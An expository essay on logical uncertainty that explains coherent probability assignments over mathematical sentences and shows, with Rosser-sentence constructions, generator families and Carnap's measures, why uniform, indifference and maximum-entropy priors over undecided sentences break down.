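# Why uniform and maximum entropy priors over undecided mathematical sentences break down

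## What it means to give a mathematical sentence a probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical statements, such as whether a certain large number is prime or whether a conjecture holds. It arises because the reasoner has not worked out the answer, or cannot, and not because anything random is happening, as with dice or the weather. Since the middle of the twentieth century, logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to say which probabilities such a reasoner should start from. The simplest proposals spread belief evenly. One gives every unsettled sentence probability one half, another weights all possible worlds equally, and a third picks the assignment with the largest entropy (a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is). All three break down in ways that can be proved and quantified.

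Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the trillionth prime number ends in 3. A buyer who considers only that there are ten possible last digits would offer 10 cents. But a prime larger than 5 cannot end in 5 or an even digit, which leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9. By a theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, these four endings occur equally often in the long run, so a buyer who knows this would offer 25 cents. A buyer with a good prime-counting program can find that the trillionth prime is 29,996,224,275,833, which makes the ticket worth exactly $1. The fair price rises at each step, even though the buyer learns nothing new about the outside world.

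*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses a harder case, the 10^100th digit of π. Nobody has the computing power to find it, but most people would still give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10. The paper's other example is a very large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. A reasonable probability that N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for N near 10^100. Mathematicians find such figures sensible, but it is much less clear why they are sensible or what general rule would produce them.

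### Unproved sentences and independent ones

A first-order language consists of symbols (names, predicates, function signs, "and", "not", "for all", "there is") and rules for building sentences from them. A theory is a set of sentences adopted as axioms. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can check it. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, with an infinite scheme of induction axioms. A completion of a theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains the axioms and, for every sentence of the language, contains either it or its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that the theorems of PA do not form a completion by constructing an arithmetical sentence that PA cannot prove if PA is consistent, and cannot refute if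 PA meets a somewhat stronger condition. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser changed the construction so that consistency is enough for both halves. The result covers every consistent theory that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list, so adding undecided sentences as new axioms, one after another, always leaves others undecided.

A sentence is undecided for a reasoner who has neither proved nor refuted it. Sometimes the reasoner has just not had enough time. For example, "The trillionth prime ends in 3" is a theorem of PA, so a reasoner who is unsure of it could prove it with more time. Other sentences are independent of the axioms, and no search for a proof from those axioms will settle them. The arithmetical sentence that expresses "PA is consistent" is one of these, provided that PA proves nothing false. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove this sentence if PA is consistent, and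 PA cannot refute it as long as PA proves nothing false.

A reasoner usually cannot tell whether an undecided sentence can be proved or disproved at all. Until November 2026, nobody had proved or disproved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how far the distribution of the primes strays from its expected pattern. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the AI system Claude, written as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The code had passed the checks by the next day. A careful person who gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 a week before the announcement would have been combining doubt about whether it was true with doubt about whether any proof existed.

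No program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is independent of PA. If one could, then for any sentence that is not independent, it could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof or a refutation. The program would then decide what PA proves, which Alonzo Church showed in 1936 to be impossible. So if a rule for assigning probabilities works only for unproved theorems, or only for independent sentences, there is no general way to know when to apply it.

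### What computation can settle

Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by their quantifiers, which determine how much a search can achieve. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all n, φ(n)", where a computation can check φ(n) for any given n. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report from 21 September, described it as unproved, and Karazoupis's *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still called it a conjecture on 4 December. If a Π1 sentence is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can refute the sentence by checking that number. So a Π1 sentence independent of PA is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

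A Π2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m with φ(n,m)", where a computation can again check φ. The twin prime conjecture is an example, since it is the claim that for every n there is a prime m larger than n such that m+2 is also prime. (Mackenzie's September 2026 article, *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, covers a record related to the conjecture.) Checking cases establishes less here. Finding a pair of twin primes beyond a million settles the case n = 1,000,000, but if the pairs did stop somewhere, no finite search could confirm it, because the next pair might lie beyond the range searched.

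The difference between searches that end and searches that may not end also applies to the probabilities themselves. An assignment P is computable if some program, given a sentence φ and a margin of error, returns a number within that margin of P(φ). It is computable in the limit if some program, given φ, produces a sequence of guesses that converges to P(φ), even if there is no bound on how far off each guess is. For example, a program can guess 1/2 for every sentence, search through proofs, and switch to 1 if it finds a proof or to 0 if it finds a refutation. Its guesses converge to 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences and 1/2 for independent ones. This limit is not computable, because a program that computed it could identify the independent sentences, which no program can do.

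Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call an assignment of this kind "approximable" and point out that a program can give a sentence any probability until the proof arrives and still converge to the right value. By that standard, 2 cents is as acceptable a price as 25 cents for the ticket on the trillionth prime, provided the program corrects the price once the calculation is done. Getting a sensible price before then requires a stronger condition than convergence.

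### The coherence axioms

Textbook probability assigns numbers to sets of outcomes, but in mathematics it is more convenient to assign them to sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists the axioms in that form: no probability is negative, logical truths have probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, present this approach as enriching the standard theory. Each sentence still corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, but the language also captures distinctions that sets do not, such as how many quantifiers a hypothesis needs.

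For a theory T the axioms take the following shape, which is close to Yuan's. Write ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". An assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to sentences is coherent if, for all sentences φ and ψ,

- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem of T;
- P(φ) = P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are equivalent;
- P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ).

Authors often treat provably equivalent sentences as one and the same, and then the first and third conditions are the whole definition.

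The familiar rules come out quickly. Let ⊤ be any theorem and apply the third axiom with ⊤ in the place of φ and φ in the place of ψ. This gives P(⊤) = P(⊤∧φ) + P(⊤∧¬φ). The left side is 1, and since ⊤∧φ is equivalent to φ and ⊤∧¬φ to ¬φ, the equation reads

P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1.

Next, suppose T proves that φ implies ψ. Then ψ∧φ is equivalent to φ, and the third axiom gives P(ψ) = P(ψ∧φ) + P(ψ∧¬φ) = P(φ) + P(ψ∧¬φ). The last term cannot be negative, so P(ψ) ≥ P(φ). In particular, a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.

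Goldbach's conjecture illustrates this monotonicity. A number is odd-factored here if it has an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, as 7, 8 and 12 do. A weaker relative of the conjecture, which 凤凰网 traces to a 2018 question on the forum MathOverflow, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two odd-factored numbers. Every prime is odd-factored, so Goldbach's conjecture implies the weaker statement, and a coherent reasoner must give the weaker one at least as high a probability. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the weaker statement. Its probability is now 1, so the inequality no longer limits the probability a reasoner can give Goldbach's conjecture.

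The usual argument that beliefs should obey these axioms is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A reasoner who would pay 60 cents for a ticket on φ and 60 cents for a ticket on ¬φ, each worth $1 if it wins, will pay $1.20 for a pair that returns exactly $1. In general, a bookmaker can find a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone whose prices are incoherent. Yuan accepts this argument as a justification of coherence but objects that the standard is too demanding for a reasoner who has not yet worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. A bookmaker who sells a ticket on a false claim about the trillionth prime also has a guaranteed profit, but it takes a long calculation to discover this.

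### Coherent assignments as mixtures of completions

Gaifman and Snir credit Rudolf Carnap with the first programme for defining probabilities on formal sentences. Carnap worked with a small fragment of logic that had names and one-place predicates but no quantifiers. *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964) moved to full first-order languages and arbitrary probabilities on them. Its central result describes every coherent assignment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent P as a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways of settling every sentence. Formally, P is coherent exactly when there is a probability measure μ on the completions of T such that P(φ) is the μ-weight of the completions that contain φ.

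A toy language shows what is going on. Let it have two basic sentences, A and B, and no axioms that connect them. There are four completions, one for each way of settling the pair:

| Completion | Weight |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 |
| A and not B | 0.3 |
| not A and B | 0.2 |
| not A and not B | 0.1 |

The probability of a sentence is the sum of the weights of the rows in which it holds. P(A) is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, P(B) is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and "A or B" gets 0.9. The third axiom holds because the rows with A split into those with B and those without. A coherent P also determines the weights. The first row must have weight P(A∧B), the second P(A∧¬B), and so on, and two uses of the third axiom show that the four add up to 1. When a reasoner learns a sentence, the rows in which it is false are deleted and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A reasoner who comes to accept B keeps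 the rows with weights 0.4 and 0.2, and the probability of A becomes 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

Arithmetic has infinitely many sentences and uncountably many completions, so a single completion will often have weight zero, and the same idea has to be expressed with a measure on sets of completions. List the sentences as φ1, φ2, φ3, .... The first n sentences divide the completions into at most 2^n groups, and P fixes the weight of each group. When further sentences split a group, the weights of the smaller groups add up to the weight of the original. A standard extension theorem of measure theory then extends these weights to a single measure (Gaifman and Snir use Carathéodory's theorem in their own setting).

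By the theorem, a coherent assignment can give an independent sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because the sentence belongs to some completions and not to others. Yuan considers a reasoner who believes the axioms of PA and later comes to believe that PA is consistent. Conditioning on the new belief removes the worlds in which PA is inconsistent, much as accepting B removed two rows. An unproved theorem belongs to every completion, so its probability is 1 under every coherent assignment, and the ticket on the trillionth prime costs a dollar from the start. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore interpret a coherent assignment as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever. Coherence also keeps the probability of "for all n, φ(n)" from exceeding the limit of the probabilities of φ(0)∧...∧φ(n), but it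 does not make the two equal. Equality is a further requirement called the Gaifman condition.

### Entropy and the case for equal weights

Any weights on the completions are coherent, so coherence alone gives a reasoner no reason to prefer 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 to some other set. Entropy is the usual tool for choosing. If n alternatives have probabilities p1, ..., pn, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

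where the sum runs over the alternatives and an alternative with probability 0 contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A reasoner who is certain of one completion has entropy 0. The weights in the table have entropy of about 1.85 bits, and four equal weights of 1/4 have exactly 2.

Equal weights always win when there are no constraints. The proof needs only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality just at x = 1. Using natural logarithms, and summing over the alternatives with positive probability,

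H − ln n = Σ p ln(1/(np)) ≤ Σ p (1/(np) − 1) = Σ 1/n − Σ p ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

So H is at most ln n, and it equals ln n only if every alternative has np = 1, so p = 1/n.

When there are constraints, one chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy them. Suppose the reasoner knows only that P(A) = 0.7. The table meets this constraint, but so do the weights 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, which have the maximum entropy, about 1.88 bits. Beyond P(A) = 0.7, the table gives B a probability of 0.6 and makes B less likely when A holds than when it fails, while the maximum entropy weights give B a probability of one half whether or not A holds. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) uses a generalisation, minimum relative entropy, when existing knowledge doesn't fix all the probabilities, and calls the resulting choice the "least dogmatic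 or biased" one. Relative entropy measures how far a distribution departs from a chosen starting distribution. When the starting distribution gives n alternatives equal weight, relative entropy equals ln n − H, so minimising it maximises H.

An older argument for equal weights does not use entropy. If a reasoner's information is symmetric between the alternatives, then swapping their names does not change the information and should not change the probabilities. Only equal weights stay the same under every such swap. This is the principle of indifference, or principle of insufficient reason, and it is how most people arrive at 1/6 for each face of an unfamiliar die. The principle is, if anything, more appealing for mathematical sentences, since a sentence such as the Riemann hypothesis has no past frequency of coming out true.

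The probabilities that symmetry gives depend on which alternatives are counted. *Resurrecting Logical Probability* sets out the standard complaint that symmetry looks like the only natural source of prior probabilities, yet different symmetry arguments give different priors for the same problem, with no principled way to choose between them. For the ticket on the trillionth prime, counting the ten possible last digits gives a price of 10 cents, while counting only "ends in 3" and "does not end in 3" gives 50 cents. A buyer who settles on 25 cents is using the fact that large primes end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so that choice of alternatives no longer expresses ignorance.

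### Four tests

A rule for assigning prior probabilities to mathematical sentences can fail several separate tests. The first is coherence under conjunction, the third axiom's requirement that the probability of φ equal the sum of the probabilities of φ∧ψ and φ∧¬ψ. The second is independence of the chosen language. The same mathematics can be written with different basic predicates or in a different order, and the probabilities should not depend on the notation. The third is computability. A reasoner who has to state a probability cannot use a rule that no program can follow, even in the limit, and a rule that a program can follow only in the limit may not be much better.

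The last test is whether the probabilities respond properly to evidence. Hutter and colleagues require that evidence be able to confirm a universal hypothesis. Gaifman and Snir explain that this fails when a consistent sentence starts with probability 0, because no evidence can then raise it. They call this dogmatism. In mathematics the evidence consists of proofs and calculations. Someone who has tabulated the last digits of the first million primes, and found that 1, 3, 7 and 9 each turn up about a quarter of the time, should offer about 25 cents for the ticket even if they have never heard of the theorem that explains the pattern.

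## Why undecided sentences cannot all be given the same probability

### Equally possible cases

The principle of indifference is nearly as old as probability theory. Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, described the theory of chance as reducing events to equally possible cases, meaning cases that "we may be equally undecided about". The probability of an event is then the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases. John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921 and collected a long list of objections to it. Most of them exploit the fact that the answer depends on how one divides up the alternatives, which is also why the ticket on the trillionth prime had several prices.

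Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) has an early example, the chance of getting heads at least once in two throws of a coin. Three of the four cases (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails) are favourable, so the answer is 3/4. Jean d'Alembert counted only three cases (heads, tails-heads, tails-tails), because nobody needs to throw again after heads, and got 2/3. Laplace replied that d'Alembert's first case combines two cases and so has probability 1/2, while the other two have 1/4 each. Van Fraassen's *Indifference* has as an epigraph Lagrange's remark that the only difficulty lies in enumerating the cases.

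The crudest way to apply the principle to sentences is to treat a sentence and its negation as the two cases and give each probability 1/2. Keynes tried this on a book of unknown colour. In a version of his example from the University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox*, red, black and blue each get probability 1/2, so three mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 3/2. Similarly, someone who has not calculated the trillionth prime has neither proved nor refuted "it ends in 1", "it ends in 3", "it ends in 7" or "it ends in 9". If each sentence gets probability 1/2, the four probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the sentences is true.

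The usual reply is to divide the alternatives as finely as possible and treat only the smallest ones as equal, as Laplace did with the coin. According to the University of Pittsburgh notes, this only appears at first to resolve the paradox. Keynes similarly proposed not applying the principle to alternatives that can be divided into further alternatives of the same form. He saw that a bare proposition never passes this test, because any proposition a divides into "a and b" and "a and not b". A theorem establishes the same for arithmetic and completely refutes the one-half rule.

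### No common value works

Suppose a rule gives every undecided sentence probability 1/2. Take sentences φ and ψ such that PA neither proves nor refutes any of φ, φ∧ψ and φ∧¬ψ. All three are then undecided for anyone who reasons from PA, however long they have been at it. The third coherence axiom requires

P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1,

but the rule says that P(φ) is 1/2.

No single probability works for every undecided sentence. If each has probability c, the same axiom gives c = c + c, so c = 0. But the negation of an undecided sentence φ is also undecided, so P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1 gives 2c = 1, and c = 1/2.

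Keynes noticed this problem with conditional probabilities. If "A is red" and "A is a red book" both have probability 1/2, then A is certain to be a book if it is red. Similarly, if φ and φ∧ψ have equal probability, then ψ is certain given φ, even though PA together with φ does not prove ψ.

A reasoner who follows the rule also loses money quickly. They will pay 50 cents for a ticket on φ∧ψ and 50 cents for a ticket on φ∧¬ψ, and they will sell a ticket on φ for 50 cents. The two tickets they bought are together worth the same as the one they sold, whether φ is true or false, so they lose 50 cents either way. The bookmaker can find these bets just by reading the sentences, whereas exploiting someone who is wrong about the trillionth prime takes a long calculation. Limited computing power is therefore a poor excuse for this mistake.

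### Why undecided sentences always split

If we assume that PA proves nothing false, we can choose φ and ψ for the proof as follows. Let φ be the sentence that expresses "PA is consistent", and let ψ express "PA+φ is consistent", where PA+φ is PA with φ as an extra axiom. Both sentences are true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove φ, so it cannot prove φ∧ψ or φ∧¬ψ. PA cannot refute φ∧ψ either, because φ∧ψ is true. If PA refuted φ∧¬ψ, then PA+φ would prove ψ and therefore its own consistency, which the second theorem also rules out.

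Every independent φ has such a partner, but proving this requires Rosser's version of the incompleteness theorem, which assumes only consistency. The weaker assumption matters because the added axiom may be false. For example, PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent if PA is, but it proves something false.

Rosser's trick is to compare proofs with refutations. Let U be any consistent theory of the form PA+φ, and give every proof a code number. Rosser's sentence ρ is equivalent, in U, to "for every proof of ρ from U there is a refutation of ρ with a code number no larger". Suppose U proved ρ. Since U is consistent, no refutation exists, and PA can confirm this for every code number up to that of the proof, because there are only finitely many to check. So U would also refute ρ, contradicting its consistency. Suppose instead that U refuted ρ. Then PA could confirm that no proof of ρ has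 a smaller code number than the refutation. Any proof of ρ would therefore have a refutation with a code number no larger, which is what ρ expresses, so U would also prove ρ, again contradicting its consistency. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with a proof verified by the Lean proof checker.

Let φ be any sentence independent of PA. PA+φ is consistent, so it has a Rosser sentence ψ that it neither proves nor refutes. PA therefore refutes neither φ∧ψ nor φ∧¬ψ, and it proves neither because it does not prove φ. Both conjunctions are thus independent of PA, and each can be split in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 mutually exclusive undecided sentences whose probabilities must add up to P(φ). If every undecided sentence had probability one half, these would add up to 512, while P(φ) would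 be one half.

### A separate coin for every sentence

Suppose we apply the one-half rule by flipping a separate fair coin for each sentence and calling the sentence true if the coin lands heads. This defines a valid probability distribution in which each sentence is called true with probability exactly 1/2, but the resulting assignments of true and false are almost never consistent.

A completion contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ for every sentence φ. If separate fair coin flips decide whether to include φ and ¬φ, exactly one of them is included with probability 1/2. For n sentences and their n negations, the probability of including exactly one from each pair is 2^−n, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ten pairs and about 8 × 10^−31 for a hundred. The total probability of all completions is therefore at most 2^−n for every n, so it is zero.

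Flipping coins only for sentences that do not begin with ¬, and giving each negation the opposite value, fixes the problem for negation but not for "and". The coins for φ, ψ and φ∧ψ can land in eight ways, and the third coin matches the value determined by the first two in only four of them. With n separate triples, the chance that all of them match is again 2^−n, so the completions still have total probability zero.

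More refined priors over sequences of coin flips have the same defect. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) considers a well-known prior that favours sequences a short program can print. The nth bit of the sequence represents the truth value of the nth sentence in a numbered list. When the reasoner accepts some sentences as true, it can update the prior on those bits, but sentences that contradict the accepted ones still keep some probability, because nothing in the prior connects the bits with the logic of the sentences they stand for.

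Discarding the inconsistent results and rescaling the rest does not work for all sentences at once, because it means dividing by the total probability of the completions, which is zero. It works for a finite list of sentences, but the probabilities then depend on the list. Suppose PA allows all four combinations of truth values for φ and ψ. On the list φ, ψ, φ∧ψ there are four consistent results, and φ is true in two of them, so its probability is 1/2. On the list φ, φ∧ψ there are three consistent results (both true, only φ true, both false), so φ gets 2/3, which is d'Alembert's fraction and arises in the same way, from counting two cases as one.

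### Coins for a family of generators

Flipping coins for fewer sentences does give a coherent assignment. The first step is to treat provably equivalent sentences as a single object. The resulting classes, with the operations "and", "or" and "not", form the Lindenbaum algebra of PA. One class is below another if PA proves that sentences in the first imply sentences in the second. The theorems therefore form the top class, the refutable sentences form the bottom class, and the classes of independent sentences lie in between. Coherent assignments already give equivalent sentences equal probabilities, so working with classes loses nothing.

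An atom of such an algebra is a class that lies above the bottom with nothing in between. A toy language with two basic sentences A and B and no axioms has 16 classes and four atoms, one for each way of settling A and B. These atoms are the smallest alternatives, and Carnap's equal weights give each of them 1/4. PA's algebra has no atoms. Kurahashi and Visser note in *Extensional Independence* (2025) that a theory's Lindenbaum algebra lacks atoms exactly when every consistent extension of the theory by one sentence is incomplete, and Rosser's theorem shows that this holds for PA. So Laplace's answer to d'Alembert, to count the cases that are not made up of others, cannot be applied to PA.

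The algebra does have another kind of building block, called independent generators. Apart from the trivial algebra with a single element, any two countable Boolean algebras without atoms are isomorphic, meaning that their elements can be matched one to one in a way that preserves "and", "or" and "not". *Varieties of truth definitions* (2023) calls the proof an easy exercise and gives as one of the simplest examples the formulas built from an infinite list of propositional variables p1, p2, p3, .... PA's algebra therefore has the same form. Its generators are sentences γ1, γ2, γ3, ... of arithmetic such that PA allows every pattern of truth values for any finite number of them, and every sentence is provably equivalent to some combination of finitely many of them.

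In some theories one can simply write the generators down. Pakhomov, Murwanashyaka and Visser (2022), in *There are no minimal essentially undecidable Theories*, use a theory J about objects sorted into groups, with at most one group of each finite size. The sentences "there is a group with exactly one member", "there is a group with exactly two members" and so on are independent generators for J. For PA no program can list a generating family, but one can still describe how to build one. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in some order. Suppose that m generators are already in place, so that there are 2^m patterns of truth values for them, and let φ be the next sentence. Define a new generator pattern by pattern:

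- where the pattern leaves φ open, the new generator agrees with φ;
- where the pattern settles φ, the new generator agrees with a Rosser sentence for PA plus that pattern.

The new generator splits every pattern in two, so it is independent of the earlier ones, and φ is now a combination of the m + 1 generators.

Now suppose a separate fair coin flip decides each generator, and the results settle every other sentence. A sentence built from m generators then has probability equal to the fraction of the 2^m rows of its truth table in which it is true. Each infinite sequence of flips yields exactly one completion. *A non-spatial frame of smashing ideals* (2026) states the general fact that the free Boolean algebra on countably many generators corresponds to the space of infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Each completion still has probability 0, but together they have probability 1, and the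 assignment is coherent. However, undecided sentences no longer all get the same probability, since γ1 gets 1/2 and γ1∧γ2 gets 1/4.

### One sentence with many probabilities

The result depends on which generators one picks. Let α be any sentence independent of PA, such as "PA is consistent". If α comes first in the order, the construction makes it the first generator and gives it probability 1/2.

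To bring the probability of α down to 1/4, we can split ¬α into three mutually exclusive parts δ1, δ2 and δ3, none of which PA refutes. By Rosser's theorem, ¬α can be split this way into any number of parts. Let β1 be α∨δ1 and β2 be α∨δ2. Both are true if α is true, only β1 is true if δ1 is, only β2 is true if δ2 is, and neither is true if δ3 is. PA rules out none of these four cases, so β1 and β2 can be the first two members of a generating family, and the construction gives the rest. Since α is equivalent to β1∧β2, it gets probability 1/4 in this family.

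We can use the same method to write α as a conjunction of k generators for any k. The pattern in which all k generators are true corresponds to α, and the other 2^k − 1 patterns correspond to parts of ¬α.

| Generators in the conjunction (k) | Parts of ¬α | P(α) | Price of a $1 ticket on α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 50 cents |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 25 cents |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1/1,024 | about 0.1 cents |

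The probability can also go up, since splitting α into 1,023 parts and leaving ¬α whole gives α a probability of 1,023/1,024. In general, splitting α into m parts and ¬α into 2^k − m parts gives α probability m/2^k, so the choice of family can bring the probability of any independent sentence arbitrarily close to any number between 0 and 1. The probability changes even though PA has the same theorems throughout and every family can express the same sentences.

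### Why logic does not favour any family

A defender of generators would have to say which family is the right one, and the algebra does not single one out. Given two families, the mapping that sends γ1 to β1, γ2 to β2 and so on extends to a mapping of the whole algebra onto itself that preserves "and", "or", "not" and provable implication. Since any independent sentence can come first in a family, some such mapping takes any independent sentence to any other. All independent sentences therefore have the same standing with respect to implication, and a rule based on implication alone would have to give them all the same probability. The short proof above shows that no coherent assignment does this. Indifference requires probabilities that respect the symmetry of the reasoner's information, so it cannot be satisfied coherently here.

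Some such mappings are computable, which counters the objection that they might be too wild for any reasoner to care about. According to *Effective inseparability, lattices, and pre-ordering relations* (2019), all algebras of PA's kind are computably isomorphic to one another, and if one class in such an algebra lies strictly below another, the part of the algebra between them is computably isomorphic to an algebra of the same kind. Given two independent sentences α and α′, a program can therefore match everything below α with everything below α′, do the same for ¬α and ¬α′, and combine the two matchings.

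One also cannot tell from the algebra what a theory is about. Saitou and Noguchi point out that PA and the standard set theory ZF, if consistent, have isomorphic Lindenbaum algebras, and conclude that the algebra of a reasonable theory does not have a rich structure. Adding an operation that takes each sentence φ to the sentence "φ is provable" makes the structure richer, and the algebras of PA and ZF are then no longer isomorphic. This gives a reasoner more facts for telling sentences apart, but it does not determine how probable any of them should be.

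Perhaps the choice could be made canonical by always splitting a sentence φ with a standard independent sentence and giving each part half the probability of φ. This requires provably equivalent sentences to split in provably equivalent ways. Kurahashi and Visser prove that no formula does this for every φ, but they construct one that does so for every φ that PA does not refute, which is all the halving rule needs. However, their formula relies on a particular way of coding proofs, and other codings may give different splits, so the choice of family still depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. The splits also miss some sentences, because they yield a family of mutually independent sentences that a program can list, and no such family generates the whole algebra. To prefer one family to another, a reasoner has to use features that provably equivalent sentences need not share, such as their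 length, basic vocabulary or number of quantifiers.

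## Equal weights on possible worlds, from Carnap to maximum entropy on infinite languages (1950–2022)

The atomic sentences of a language with names and basic predicates are an obvious family of generators. Each applies one basic predicate to named individuals, as in "a is F". If no axioms connect them, they can be true or false in any pattern, so flipping a fair coin for each one gives a coherent probability assignment. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described the same assignment as equal weight on every possible world the language can describe. He believed Ludwig Wittgenstein had meant this measure in a brief passage of the *Tractatus*.

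### Carnap's two measures

A state description is a full list of which named individuals have which basic predicates. With one predicate F and n individuals, there are 2^n state descriptions, and equal weighting gives each of them 2^−n. Suppose there are three individuals, a, b and c, and a and b turn out to be F. Two of the eight state descriptions remain, and c is F in one of them, so the probability that c is F is still 1/2. In general, after k positive cases, 2^(n−k) state descriptions remain, and the next individual is F in half of them.

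"All n individuals are F" holds in a single state description, so its probability under equal weights is 2^−n, which is about one in a million for n = 20 and tends to zero as n grows. Positive cases raise this probability only because fewer individuals remain. Once ten of the 20 have turned out to be F, it is 2^−10. Someone who treats "is the sum of two primes" as a basic predicate of even numbers, and who has checked a million of them, would still assign probability 1/2 to the next one being such a sum.

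Carnap rejected equal weights for this reason. The measure he preferred groups state descriptions that can be turned into one another by swapping individuals. It gives each group the same weight and divides that weight equally among the group's members. With three individuals there are four groups, for zero, one, two and three Fs, and each gets 1/4. The state description in which all three are F is alone in its group, so it gets 1/4. The one in which only a and b are F shares its group with two others, so it gets 1/12. Given that a and b are F, the probability that c is F is therefore (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

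The general rule follows because, under this measure, the first n individuals are all F with probability 1/(n+1), however many other individuals there are. After n positive cases, the next one is therefore F with probability (1/(n+2))/(1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it gives 11/12 after ten positive cases. But general statements still get very low probabilities in large domains. In a domain of N individuals, "all are F" starts at 1/(N+1) and rises to (n+1)/(N+1) after n positive cases. Both numbers tend to zero as N grows without limit and n stays fixed, so a million successful checks would leave Goldbach's conjecture at probability 0.

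In 1952 Carnap put both measures into a continuum with one parameter, λ. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives the formula for a single predicate: if m of the first k individuals were F, the next is F with probability (m + λ/2)/(k + λ). If all of the first ten were F, the formula gives the following.

| λ | Probability that the next case is positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
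| 2 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| ∞ | 0.5 |

Equal weights on state descriptions correspond to λ = ∞, and Carnap's preferred measure corresponds to λ = 2. Williamson objects that Carnap gave little guidance on which λ to choose. The choice matters because it determines in advance how fast the reasoner will learn.

### The choice of basic predicates

Both measures depend on which predicates the language treats as basic. If F is basic, equal weights give "a is F" probability 1/2. If the language instead has basic predicates G and H and defines F as "G and H", then "a is F" is true in only one of the four possible descriptions of a, so its probability is 1/4.

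The choice of predicates can also produce two of the earlier prices for the ticket on the trillionth prime. If "ends in 3" is a basic predicate, the ticket costs 50 cents. If the basic predicates are instead G, "the last digit is below 5", and H, "the last digit is 3 or 7", the ticket costs 25 cents, because 3 is the only possible last digit that satisfies both.

*Probabilities on Finite Models* (Fagin 1976) points out that the probability Carnap's preferred measure gives a sentence depends even on predicates the sentence does not mention. With two individuals and F as the only predicate, there are three groups, and "both are F" has probability 1/3. If an unrelated predicate G is added, each individual falls under one of four combinations, which makes ten groups. Both individuals are F in three of them, so the probability drops to 3/10. Predictions change too. After ten individuals that are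 all F, the probability that the next one is F drops from 11/12 to 12/14. Equal weights on state descriptions do not have this particular defect, because an extra predicate multiplies all the counts by the same factor.

Williamson accepts that probabilities depend on the language but argues that this is fairly harmless, because languages evolve to represent the world efficiently and so their basic vocabulary is a kind of evidence. That may be right for words like "red" or "heavy", but it is less convincing for arithmetic, where logicians choose basic symbols largely because they allow short axioms, and where several choices yield the same theorems.

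### The zero-one law

State descriptions settle sentences about named individuals. For sentences with quantifiers, the natural extension is to count structures. In a relational language, which has basic predicates and relations but no names or function signs, a structure consists of a set of individuals and a specification of which predicates and relations hold of them. With individuals 1 to N and one two-place relation R, there are N² yes-or-no questions and therefore 2^(N²) structures, which is 16 for N = 2, 512 for N = 3 and about 10^30 for N = 10. The probability of a sentence for size N is the fraction of these structures in which it is true, and one then lets N grow. This method was later called "random worlds".

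A given individual bears R to nothing with probability 2^−N, so the sentence "everything bears R to something" is false with probability at most N·2^−N. This bound is under 1% for N = 10 and about 2 in 100,000 for N = 20. The probability of "something bears R to everything" has the same upper bound, so it tends to 0 as N grows.

As the domain grows, the probability of every first-order sentence in a relational language tends to either 0 or 1. Glebskii and three co-authors published this zero-one law in 1969, and Blass and Gurevich (2007) recount that Fagin rediscovered it with a simpler proof.

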